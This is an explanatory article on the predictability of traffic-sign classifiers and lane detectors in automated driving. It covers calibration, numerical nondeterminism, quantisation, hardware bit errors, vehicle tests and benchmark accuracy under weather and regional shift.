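# How predictable are traffic-sign classifiers, lane detectors and other narrow neural networks in automated driving?

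## What are these networks, and what does it mean for their outputs to be predictable?

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen and a computer that runs neural networks on its images. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from example data. Driver assistance systems often run several such networks side by side, such as one that classifies traffic signs and another that locates lane lines. Each is a narrow component, meaning a trained network with one fixed task and a fixed form of output that serves as one part of a driving system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines the similar term "narrow AI" as a system that focuses on defined tasks to address a specific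 problem.

Other parts of the car act on these outputs, often before anyone has seen them. The designers of those parts need to know what the outputs will be, or at least how they will go wrong. Engineers describe these networks as both predictable and unpredictable, largely because "predictable" can refer to several different properties.

### One camera frame

Suppose a car travels at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and its camera takes 30 frames a second, so the car moves one metre between frames. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. One network searches the frame for anything that resembles a sign and returns a box around it. Ordinary software cuts out the box, scales it to a standard size, say 48 by 48 pixels, and passes it to the traffic-sign classifier. The lane detector receives the same frame. The sign label goes to the dashboard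 or a speed limiter, and the lane geometry goes to a warning function or a controller that steers the car. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) treats this division into sensing, perception, planning and control as the standard modular design. Some manufacturers instead train one large network to go from camera images to a driving path, and much of what holds for narrow components does not apply to such networks.

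A traffic-sign classifier returns one label from a fixed list, with a score for each label. The 6,912 pixel values (48 × 48 × 3) pass through layers of multiplication and addition, with simple nonlinear steps in between, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer yields one raw score zₖ for each label k. The softmax formula then turns the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

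pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the list held only the speed limits 30, 50 and 80, and the raw scores were 1, 3 and 4, the exponentials would be 2.7, 20.1 and 54.6. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.035, 0.26 and 0.705. The classifier outputs "80" with a confidence score of 0.705.

The formula cannot return "none of these" unless the list includes such a label. If the first network mistakes a pizza advertisement for a sign, the advertisement will be classified as some speed limit. The formula also depends only on the differences between raw scores, so −9, −7 and −6 produce exactly the same three numbers as 1, 3 and 4. This discards anything the overall level of the raw scores might have revealed about an odd image. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue by four Bosch engineers, warns against reading softmax values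 as the probability that the output is correct. Softmax assumes a closed world with a fixed set of classes, but roads contain things outside those classes.

A lane detector has a different kind of output. It takes the road image and returns the position and shape of the lane lines, either as a row of points along each line or directly as the coefficients of a curve. Software that knows the camera's height and tilt can project the points onto the road surface and fit, for each line, something like

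y(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x²

where x is the distance ahead of the car and y the distance to its left. The coefficient c₀ is the sideways distance to the line beside the car, c₁ is the angle between car and line (for small angles, in radians), and c₂ describes the bend. Say the left line has c₀ = 1.9 m and the right line c₀ = −1.6 m. The lane is then 3.5 m wide with its centre 0.15 m to the car's left, so the lateral offset is 0.15 m to the right. If both lines have c₁ = 0.01 on a straight road, the car points about half a degree to the right of the lane and drifts that way at 0.3 metres per second. A car 1.8 m wide has 0.7 m left on that side and will touch the line in a little over two seconds unless something corrects it.

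A sign classifier's label is therefore either right or wrong, and the list of possible wrong labels is short, whereas a lane estimate is almost never exact and its error varies in size and direction. An error of ten centimetres may be harmless where an error of eighty centimetres is not.

### Training and fixed weights

To train a classifier, people label a large set of images, and a training program runs the network on them, computes a loss and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score the network gave the true label. In the example above, the loss is 0.35 if the sign really was an 80 and 3.35 if it was a 30. Abrecht and colleagues point out that cross-entropy ignores which mistakes are dangerous. Misreading a 30 sign as an 80 adds the same loss as misreading an 80 sign as a 30,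 if the true label receives the same score in both cases.

After training, engineers freeze the weights and install the network in the car. Usually, the network does not keep learning there, and its weights change only with a software update.

Because nobody has written down what an 80 sign looks like, the training images stand in for a specification. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI in safety functions (the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition), a network cannot learn what its data lack, and it learns what they contain only imperfectly. The report also explains that engineers can often check the program that does the arithmetic by established methods, but the weights are often too complex for anyone to analyse. Abrecht and colleagues add that two networks can perform equally well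 by their loss functions and still have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

### Confusion and calibration

An average error rate gives a designer little useful information. A confusion matrix is a table that shows how often a classifier assigns each label to images of each true class. The one below uses made-up counts for three signs, with 1,000 images of each.

| True sign | Output "30" | Output "50" | Output "80" |
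|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 990 | 4 | 6 |
| 50 | 5 | 992 | 3 |
| 80 | 38 | 2 | 960 |

The classifier gets 2,942 of 3,000 images right, or 98.1 per cent. In about two thirds of its errors, it classifies an 80 sign as a 30, which would slow a car needlessly on a fast road. It makes the opposite error only six times, but that error could send a car past a school at 80.

The figures in the table also depend on the test having equal numbers of each sign. On a road with ten times as many 80 signs as 30 signs, the same network would give 380 false "30" outputs for every 990 correct ones, ignoring the 50 signs. More than a quarter of its "30" outputs would be wrong, compared with under 4 per cent in the balanced test.

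Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and the share of outputs that are correct. Of all the outputs with a score near 0.9, about 90 per cent should be right. To measure this, engineers sort n test outputs into bins by confidence score. For each bin Bₘ they compare the share of correct outputs, acc(Bₘ), with the average score, conf(Bₘ), and then take the weighted average of the gaps, the expected calibration error:

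ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

If a network produces 800 outputs with an average score of 0.99, of which 97 per cent are right, and 200 with an average score of 0.80, of which 70 per cent are right, its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. The error can be small even when the network is grossly overconfident on snow-covered signs, provided the test set contains few of them. Abrecht and colleagues describe the confidence estimates of deep networks as typically poorly calibrated unless engineers correct them in a separate step, and even then calibration degrades on images unlike the training data.

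### The conditions of use

Every driving function has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. The Society of Automotive Engineers' definition, which Abrecht and colleagues use, also includes time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Such a description is necessarily coarse. "Motorway, daylight, no snow" specifies almost nothing about the pixels that reach the network, and the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite.

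A car can therefore stay inside its operational design domain and still record images unlike any in the training set. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a network receives in use and those it was trained on. It can develop over time, as seasons change, sensors age and new things appear on the road. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many older datasets lack, so a detector trained on them would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians. The shift can also be present from the first day, for instance because the engineers recorded their training images with a different camera or in a different region.

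A triggering condition is a circumstance in the scene, such as glare or a worn marking, that exposes a weakness of the network. The term comes from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even though no part has broken. In the standard's model, a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in a component, which then produces an inadequate output that may or may not lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate this with an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. The network has never trained on anything similar and mislabels it. The car drives on if the wrong label doesn't call for a stop, but the error does no harm if the label belongs to another sign that requires stopping.

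### Four senses of predictability

*Repeatability* means that the same input to the same installed network gives the same output. This is close to the everyday notion of predictability. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what it means to feel able to predict how an AI system behaves, and one answered that a given input should always produce the same output. Fixed weights and arithmetic suggest that a narrow component should be repeatable, though hardware and software can cause its output to vary.

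*Local stability* means that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged or change it only slightly. A network can be repeatable without being locally stable. Suppose an engineer replays one recorded frame a hundred times and a traffic-sign classifier outputs "80" every time. The next frame, taken one metre further on, looks the same to a person, but the classifier outputs "30" every time. Abrecht and colleagues report this kind of flicker in object detectors, which may find an object only sporadically over a short stretch of video, or with widely varying confidence. Deliberate changes can be even smaller. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes perturbations, generally imperceptible in images, that an optimisation procedure crafts to produce a vastly different output.

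*Statistical predictability* means knowing a network's error rate over a stated range of driving conditions, within stated limits. A network can be locally stable without being statistically predictable. For example, on a road with worn white paint, a lane detector might follow a shiny seam of repair tar half a metre to one side. If it does so in every frame, despite slight changes in light or sensor noise, its output is stable but wrong. Its error rate on the roads where the car will drive is unknown if nobody has counted how common such seams are there.

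The fourth sense is *foreseeable failure*, an error whose triggering condition someone can name before it happens. A good error rate does not make failures foreseeable. Suppose fleet data show, month after month, that the classifier misreports between one and two in every thousand speed signs on a country's motorways. A designer can plan with that figure. But one of those errors may come from a condition no engineer had listed, such as an overhead cable whose shadow, for ten minutes on spring mornings, closes the open side of a 3 and makes it look like an 8.

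The senses also do not form a scale on which each includes the ones before. An engineer may be able to foresee a failure, knowing that a low sun over wet asphalt hides lane lines from the camera, but have no idea how many kilometres a year the fleet drives in such light.

Papers on other systems make parts of the same distinction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which draws on aviation, nuclear power, automated vehicles and other safety-critical fields, distinguishes repeatable behaviour under expected conditions from predictability, by which it means well-characterised ways of failing. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because a failure can itself be predictable. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) argues that "frozen" systems are unpredictable too, and so rejects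 the common idea that unpredictability comes from systems that keep learning.

### How standards use the word

ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, defines predictability as a "property of an AI system that enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for the committee's own drafting, reproduces the wording and its origin. The committee adapted it from a 2019 report in which the assumptions concerned the processing of personal data. The definition leaves open which assumptions have to be reliable, and a supplier whose network was merely repeatable could claim with some justice to meet it. (In the same vocabulary "prediction" means any primary output of an AI system, whether or not it concerns the future. A sign label is a prediction in this sense.)

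Clause 9.2.4 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, says that people often call AI outputs non-predictable or probabilistic, although the algorithm itself is deterministic. Clause 8.4.1 explains that the environment has a vast and constantly changing set of possible states, and a model that generalises well over a finite number of them may not react appropriately to every other one. Together, the clauses imply that the outputs are repeatable but that failures may not be foreseeable. The uncertainty is about which image will come from the road next and how the network will respond to images nobody has tried. For local stability, the closest terms are "stability" and "sensitivity", which have their own clauses in ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023).

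The specification for cars is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It takes its safety-related properties from the broader set in ISO/IEC 22989, and uses that standard's definitions of AI terms unless they conflict with safety-specific ones. Pavlitska and colleagues list the properties that concern the model: robustness, generalisation capability, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that the specification recommends that developers use these properties as one source of safety requirements. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues instead use "predictability" for how well other road users can anticipate what the whole vehicle will do, which is a property of its driving and not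 of any one network.

### The dispute

Engineers disagree about how much reassurance to take from the narrowness of the task. Some consider these networks tractable because a sign classifier can only return one of a short list of labels, so a designer can work through the consequences of each mistake in advance. One developer interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) gave this view some support, reporting that cutting functions had made the system more predictable and reduced the number of unexplained results, and that the team had so far explained every faulty one. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) adds that an open-ended environment is a problem for conventional software too, although it treats the robustness of the relation between input and output as a problem specific to AI. Critics, notably Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, stress the failures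 that nobody foresaw. Even with few outputs, the range of possible inputs is vast. The number of possible 48-by-48 colour images, at 256 levels per value, has more than 16,000 digits. Abrecht and colleagues, who write about networks with richer outputs than a single label, also note that rare events can matter as much for safety as frequent ones, and that testing will not uncover every unwanted property. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since the developer's team explained faults after they occurred, which does not show that it could have foreseen them. The remaining disagreement is partly empirical and depends on whether new triggering conditions become scarce as a fleet covers more distance.

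## Does the same image always produce the same output?

A network with frozen weights is a mathematical function. If x is the image, w the weights and f the fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, the output is

y = f(x, w)

and the formula leaves no room for chance. Some training methods do use random numbers, for instance to switch off parts of the network at random (dropout), but engineers disable them before the network goes into a car.

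But the input has to be exactly the same. Two photographs of the same sign differ in thousands of pixel values. Some lane detectors also use results from earlier frames, so the same frame can produce different lane lines depending on which frames came before it.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A network running on a chip also computes a slightly different function from its mathematical definition. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a training run that outsiders can audit step by step, calls a computation deterministic if it returns the same result every time on one machine with one software environment, and reproducible if it returns the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. A deterministic computation may not be reproducible, because computers round numbers and the rounding can differ between hardware.

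Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits, and a classifier's raw score for "80" is the sum of 10.0 and five contributions of 0.04. If the machine adds the small numbers to 10.0 one at a time, each result of 10.04 rounds back to 10.0, so the final score is 10.0. If it adds the small numbers to each other first, it gets 0.20 and a final score of 10.2. If the raw score for "30" is 10.1, the classifier outputs "30" in the first case and "80" in the second, from the same image and weights.

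Parallel chips split long sums among many arithmetic units, and different chips split them differently. On graphics processors, the order of addition can vary from run to run when units add their results to a shared total as they finish. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), which compares such operations with deterministic replacements, describes deep learning as sometimes extremely sensitive to this order.

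If a new order moves each of a classifier's raw scores by at most δ, the top label cannot change as long as it leads the runner-up by more than 2δ. An ordinary 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so δ is usually tiny. Even with δ = 0.001 and two labels sharing all the confidence, the label could change only for images with a top confidence score below about 0.5005.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards, which are cheap computers with ARM processors, and compared the outputs for 1,000 images. With one set of arithmetic routines, all four boards produced identical outputs down to the last bit. When they switched one board to a second set of routines, all 1,000 outputs changed, although on average the first 15 of 23 fraction bits still agreed (four to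 five decimal digits). None of the labels changed, but with a sample of 1,000 images, the true rate of label changes could still be up to about 0.3 per cent.

In earlier work on PC-type processors, Schlögl and colleagues ran one program with one network on 75 platforms and got as many as 26 distinct sets of outputs. Images that they had constructed to lie on the boundary between two labels changed label from one processor to another.

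A manufacturer can avoid most of this variation by fixing the chip, the routines and the order of addition. It is more likely when engineers test a network on a workstation and then install it on a different chip. Engineers may also be wrong about which routines are running. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested the second set of routines in a standard software package, the package ran the ordinary ones and gave no error message.

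### Conversion to eight bits

Embedded chips increasingly run networks in 8-bit whole numbers, which saves memory and time. The conversion, called quantisation, replaces each weight w with a whole number q of steps of size s:

q = round(w / s), so that the chip in effect uses s × q instead of w

If the largest weight is 1 and q runs from −127 to 127, the step size s is 1/127, or about 0.0079. A weight of 0.300 becomes 38 steps, or 0.299, and a weight of 0.003 becomes zero. The values passed between layers are rounded similarly. The rounded network computes a slightly different function, so it consistently gives some images a different label than the original network does.

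Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also counted these changes. Conversion changed the label of 27 of the 1,000 images (2.7 per cent) for their small classifier. For two widely used larger networks, it changed the labels of 40 of 500 images (8.0 per cent) with MobileNetV2 and 34 of 500 (6.8 per cent) with ResNet50V2. A changed label may not be a new mistake, because the original label may have been wrong. In the small classifier, the changes were concentrated where confidence was low. The original network's average confidence score was 0.42 on the images whose labels changed and 0.83 overall, and no image with an original score of at least 0.5 changed label.

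The rates would probably be lower for a good traffic-sign classifier. The images showed animals, vehicles and other everyday objects, and the small network classified only 63.4 per cent of them correctly, so its top scores were often close enough for a small change to alter the label. Still, a supplier who quotes the original network's accuracy is describing a different function from the one in the car. Running both versions on the same sign images would show how many labels differ.

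In exchange, the converted network is easier to reproduce. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order as long as nothing overflows, and every 8-bit output in these experiments was identical across the ARM chips and routines. Some older PC-type processors are an exception because they add products in pairs and cap each sum at 32,767. The pair 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 comes to 36,900 and is reduced to 32,767, but pairing the same products differently might keep every sum below the cap.

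### Bit errors in hardware

The chip can also malfunction. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this a soft error because it doesn't permanently damage the chip.

The harm from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. In the usual 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and 23 hold the fraction. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to 0.50000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a study of a commercial chip for neural networks, reviews earlier experiments in which single flips in the most significant bits of the weights could make the output nearly random.

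Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, injected single bit flips into the intermediate results of eight networks. One network classified real traffic signs with 99.74 per cent accuracy, and two predicted a steering angle directly from a camera image. They chose ten images per network, all of which it handled correctly, and ran 3,000 to 5,000 injections. One flip changed the predicted steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees.

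Their remedy, Ranger, works because harmful faults usually produce abnormally large numbers. They ran the network on a fifth of the training images, recorded the largest value at each activation step, and then reduced any larger value to that limit. If the limit is 10 and a fault turns a 2 into 1,026, the next layer receives 10. That is still wrong, but the network can often tolerate the smaller error. In the steering example above, the corrected output was 156.91 degrees.

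| Networks | Faults that corrupted the output, without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Nvidia Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% |

Chen and colleagues counted a classifier's output as corrupted if the label was wrong, and a steering network's if it deviated by more than a threshold. They used four thresholds between 15 and 120 degrees. They attribute the weaker result for Dave to its final step, an arctangent, which can turn a small deviation into a large one. The limits did not reduce any network's accuracy without faults, and they added about half a per cent to the computation.

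Clause 9.4.4 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes the vulnerability of deep networks to soft errors as low. A corruption rate of 15 per cent can be consistent with that because it is a rate per fault. Chen and colleagues counted only faults that had already reached the calculation, and how often a car suffers such a fault depends on its chip. They assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, and they left out the last layer, where limits do not help. They cite a ceiling of 10 failures per billion hours from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. If every corrupted output counted as a failure, a chip running the unprotected classifiers could have 67 of these faults per billion hours before reaching that ceiling, or about 2,270 with the limits in place.

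Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, provide evidence for both views. They flipped bits in the weights of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, while it drove in a simulator. Openpilot's main network is not a narrow one, since it estimates lane lines, the vehicle ahead and the car's own path together. They flipped two bits at a time because standard error-correcting memory repairs single flips but not double ones. The car left its lane in 1 per cent of runs with no flips and in 1 per cent of runs with two random flips. When they searched for the most damaging bits and timed the flips to a risky moment, the car left its lane in 76 per cent of runs.

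"Low" therefore fairly describes the average random fault in the weights, but not the worst one. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 53 billion possible double flips, so random sampling will rarely find the dangerous ones. Clause 9.4.4 also suggests injecting faults into individual weights and mentions that analysis can locate the vulnerable parts of a classifier, which is more useful to a designer than the general rating of "low".

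### Retrained networks

A software update can replace all of a network's weights. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Abrecht and colleagues' warning that equally good networks can have different weaknesses has a well-known precedent in 2020 work by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, who called the problem underspecification. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test but differed more under stress, such as added blur or pixelation.

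Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two networks agree on individual images. If each classifies 980 of 1,000 sign images correctly, they may make identical mistakes and never disagree, or they may fail on entirely different images and disagree on 40. An update can also raise accuracy while introducing new errors. If the number of correct labels rises from 980 to 985, the update may have corrected five errors and introduced none, or it may have corrected all 20 and introduced 15 on signs that the old network classified correctly.

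In the conversion experiments, rounding the weights of MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2 without retraining changed 7 to 8 per cent of their labels. Retraining usually changes the weights much more than rounding does, so it could plausibly change at least as many labels on images of similar difficulty. It can also correct errors, which rounding does only by chance. A car maker that repeats its tests after an update therefore needs to compare the two versions image by image.

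### Cars of one model

Two cars of the same model and year may run different software on different computers. *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020) tested three 2018 Model 3 cars, rented through a car-sharing service in March 2020. The same person drove every car in daylight, completing one motorway test and three closed-track tests ten times each per car.

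In one track test, painted lines and a row of traffic cones required each car to move from the right-hand lane into the middle one at 40 km/h. Cars 1 and 3 avoided the cones in all ten runs. Car 2 failed to steer away in all ten, and the driver had to intervene. In another test, the driver nudged the car towards the edge of the track with only cruise control on. In half of the 28 valid runs, the car neither warned him nor steered back.

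In the third track test, the cars drove at 56 km/h from a marked straight into two sharp bends without lane markings. The driver kept his hands off the wheel and ignored every alert. All 30 runs ended in a safe stop, but the location of the first alert varied between runs, falling in one of three widely separated places.

| Distance into the bends at the first alert | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
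| 13–53 m | 0 runs | 5 runs | 0 runs |
| 186–234 m | 9 runs | 0 runs | 6 runs |
| 378–382 m | 1 run | 5 runs | 4 runs |

Some of the results clearly have little to do with a neural network. In every car, the second alert followed the first after 10 seconds, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a second, as one would expect from an ordinary timer. On the motorway, the cars allowed about 32 seconds of hands-free driving between alerts, while Tesla's documentation implied 25, which is a discrepancy between the documentation and the timing logic rather than a perception error.

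Car 2's failure at the cones is harder to explain. It failed all ten times, which suggests a systematic cause, possibly a different network. But car 2 also had a newer computer chip, all-wheel drive and, according to the study's main text, a software version that neither of the other cars used. (An appendix table contradicts the text about which car ran which version.) A change in the planning software could have caused the failures even if perception was identical. The owner also reported similar trouble in the first hour or two after fast charging, and car 2 had been charged shortly before the tests.

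The best evidence of variable perception comes from car 2 in the bends, because its chip and software were presumably the same in every run. It gave its first alert early in five runs and very late in the other five. Bauchwitz and Cummings found that the sky was brighter in the runs with early alerts (178 against 163 on a scale from 0 to 255), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Their camera adjusted its own exposure, which may have hidden part of the variation. Light could plausibly have affected the alerts, because direct sun can saturate a camera's pixels (*UNC Duke AV supplemental report*, 2023).

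No two runs supplied the same images, so none of this shows that the network gave different outputs for the same image. The sun moved, and a few centimetres' difference in steering changed every later frame. Later tests of complete cars have the same limitation. *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* (2025) covers 148 tests of collision warning and emergency braking on five Model 3 cars over four calendar years. A changed result could come from the network, another sensor or the braking logic. To tell these causes apart, engineers would have to record the camera frames from one run and replay them on each car's computer. If the outputs matched, the cause would have to be the images or another part of the car.

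## How accurately do networks read traffic signs, in tests and on the road?

A traffic-sign classifier's error rate depends heavily on who chose the images. On the best-known benchmark, networks have made fewer errors than people for more than a decade. On the road, a new car can display the wrong speed limit after a quarter of limit changes, although misread signs cause only some of those errors.

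### The German benchmark

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, or GTSRB, dates from a competition in 2011. It has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images, each cropped to one sign from one of 43 classes. Johannes Stallkamp and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2012 that people classified the test images correctly 98.84 per cent of the time on average. The winning entry, which averaged the scores of a committee of neural networks, was right 99.46 per cent of the time, making about 68 errors compared with about 146 for the average person.

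The 12,630 test images show only about 421 physical signs, or ten per class on average, because Stallkamp and colleagues filmed signs from a moving car and kept 30 frames from each approach. The committee's 68 errors could come from three badly damaged signs that it misread for most of the approach, or from 68 signs that it misread in one frame each. Only in the second case could a car correct the error by using the other 29 frames.

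The tracks also matter in training, where engineers usually set aside some of the images to check progress. If they pick these at random, frames of the same sign end up in both the training set and the set-aside images, and the check partly measures how well the network has memorized individual signs. To avoid this, they need to set aside whole tracks.

GTSRB is an easy test in other respects. Every image is already cropped around a sign, so the classifier never receives an advertisement or part of a lorry. All the signs come from Germany, and each belongs to one of the benchmark's classes.

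### Signs that look alike

Traffic signs have few shapes and colours, and a good network seldom confuses a red-bordered disc with a blue disc or a triangle. Most confusion is between signs that share a shape and border and differ only in their digits or a small black pictogram, such as two speed limits or two triangular warning signs. In Stallkamp and colleagues' results, the committee of networks scored about 99.5 per cent on speed limits, where people averaged about 97.6 per cent, and about 99.1 per cent on the triangular signs.

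Errors in a confusion matrix for traffic signs fall in a few clusters and are close to zero elsewhere, which helps designers foresee which wrong labels are likely. Unfortunately, one of those clusters is the speed-limit signs, where confusing the digits gives the car the wrong limit.

Distance makes these confusions more likely. A sign of diameter D at distance d covers about

n = f × D / d

pixels across, where f is the focal length of the camera measured in pixels. A camera that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 51 degrees has an f of about 2,000. A 60-centimetre sign then covers 15 pixels at 80 metres, 30 pixels at 40 metres and 60 pixels at 20 metres. If each digit takes up a quarter of the width, the network has to tell a 3 from an 8 at 40 metres using seven or eight pixels. At 108 km/h, the car covers the distance from 80 to 20 metres in two seconds, so its first images of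 a sign are far worse than its last.

### Rotation, light and noise

Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, tested two GTSRB networks on altered images. One, which they adapted from a large general image network, was 99.0 per cent accurate. The other, a smaller network they trained from scratch, was 97.4 per cent accurate. For each kind of alteration, they set a range, such as rotation within a certain angle, and searched it for a version of each image that the network would misread. An image counted as robust only if they found none. They excluded images that the network misread before any alteration.

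By this strict measure, at least 93.9 per cent of the images withstood random grain, rotation, and uniform changes in brightness or hue. Both networks had been trained on most of these changes, through random rotations of up to 15 degrees and random shifts in colour and brightness. The networks were much less robust when some parts of the sign became brighter and others darker, as happens in patchy shade. Very few images withstood a sticker of variable size and position. When Berghoff and colleagues examined the smaller network's failures, direct sunlight and very low brightness stood out as identifiable conditions.

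The more accurate network was less robust when the alteration could change every pixel by a small amount. Almost no images withstood the alteration with that network, compared with about half with the less accurate one.

Combined alterations caused more failures than either alone. In one example, 94.7 per cent of images withstood shifts in position, 93.0 per cent withstood changes in scale, and 85.5 per cent withstood both together. At most 12.3 per cent (5.3 + 7.0) can have failed at least one of the single tests, but 14.5 per cent failed the combined test, so at least 2.2 per cent failed it after passing both single tests. An engineer who tests conditions one at a time will miss such cases, and there are far too many combinations to test them all.

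The test behind these scores counts a failure if any angle in the range causes one, whereas a car sees a sign at one angle, so the scores are not error rates for driving. Berghoff and colleagues also expect networks in production cars to be more robust on average, since manufacturers can spend far more on training.

### Snow and rain

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tested how snow and rain affect sign recognition. They used CURE-TSR, a collection of about 2.2 million real and simulated images of 14 kinds of sign, with twelve types of degradation at five levels of severity. They trained small networks on 19,610 clean images, scaled to 32 by 32 pixels, and tested them on 3,334 images at each level of snow and rain. They repeated every training run five times and averaged the results.

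Accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply as the snow got heavier. One network, trained to resist tiny pixel changes but never trained on snow, still classified 96.6 per cent of the signs correctly at snow level 2, but fewer than 70 per cent at level 5. Its expected calibration error rose from 4.7 per cent to more than 30 per cent. Results from light snow would therefore have misled an engineer about how the network performs in heavy snow.

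Other networks trained on altered images as well as clean ones. AugMix makes the altered images by mixing generic image changes. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, develops a different approach for many kinds of natural change. A second network learns how a condition such as snow alters an image, and can then add realistic snow to any clean image.

| Training images | Correct in heaviest snow | Correct in heaviest rain |
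|---|---|---|
| Clean only | under 70% | 57.9% |
| Clean and AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Clean and generated weather, chosen at random | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Clean and generated weather, chosen to be difficult | 75.8% | 62.8% |

AugMix is a training method meant to make networks more robust, but in heavy rain a network trained with it read 29.7 per cent of signs correctly, roughly half the accuracy of a network trained without any such method. The AugMix network's calibration error was 54.6 per cent. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 84 per cent (29.7 + 54.6).

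The best training for heavy rain was also hard to predict. When tested in level-5 rain, networks trained on difficult examples of level-5 rain read 62.8 per cent of signs correctly, while networks trained the same way on level-2 rain read 70.2 per cent. For snow, training on the heavier level worked better, by two to three percentage points for some methods.

The networks here were tiny by current standards, and the weather was an effect added to the images, so the percentages do not carry over to a production car. But when accuracy falls this steeply in bad weather, the overall error rate depends heavily on how often the car meets such weather. Suppose a classifier misreads 1 per cent of signs in ordinary weather and 42 per cent in the heaviest rain. If the car passes 1 per cent of its signs in such rain, the overall error rate is 1.4 per cent. If a wet month raises that share to 3 per cent,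 the error rate rises to 2.2 per cent, an increase of more than half, even though the network has not changed.

### Other regions, rare signs and small images

Car makers sell the same model in many countries, so they need networks that recognize far more than the 43 German classes. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged public datasets and internet images from around the world into TS-1M, which has 454 classes, about 1.03 million training images and 234,000 test images. These totals include copies with artificial changes such as blur. The team then trained 19 networks and tested each under several conditions.

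For the regional test, the researchers retrained each network for every target dataset, first removing that dataset and all other images from its region. For the one worldwide dataset among the ten targets, they removed only the dataset itself. In the table below, rare classes have fewer than 40 test images, and small images are under 30 by 30 pixels.

| Network | Weights (millions) | All test images | Left-out regions and datasets | Rare classes | Small images |
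|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 2.5 | 92.7% | 89.0% | 80.9% | 87.9% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 | 92.6% | 89.0% | 83.8% | 87.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 50.2 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 87.8% | 90.9% |
| CLIP | 149.6 | 95.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The first two networks are almost equally accurate overall but differ by three percentage points on rare classes. A supplier who chose between them by overall accuracy could therefore lose accuracy on the signs for which it has the fewest test images.

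The regional averages also hide large differences. ResNet50 correctly classified 94.9 per cent of the German images and 95.1 per cent of the Belgian images without training on either region, but only 84.6 per cent of the Polish images and 85.0 per cent of the Slovenian images. The Polish and Slovenian datasets have more classes (92 and 200, against 43 in GTSRB), which may explain part of the gap. Wrong labels in the Polish dataset are unlikely to explain much of it, because CLIP scored 97.2 per cent on that dataset.

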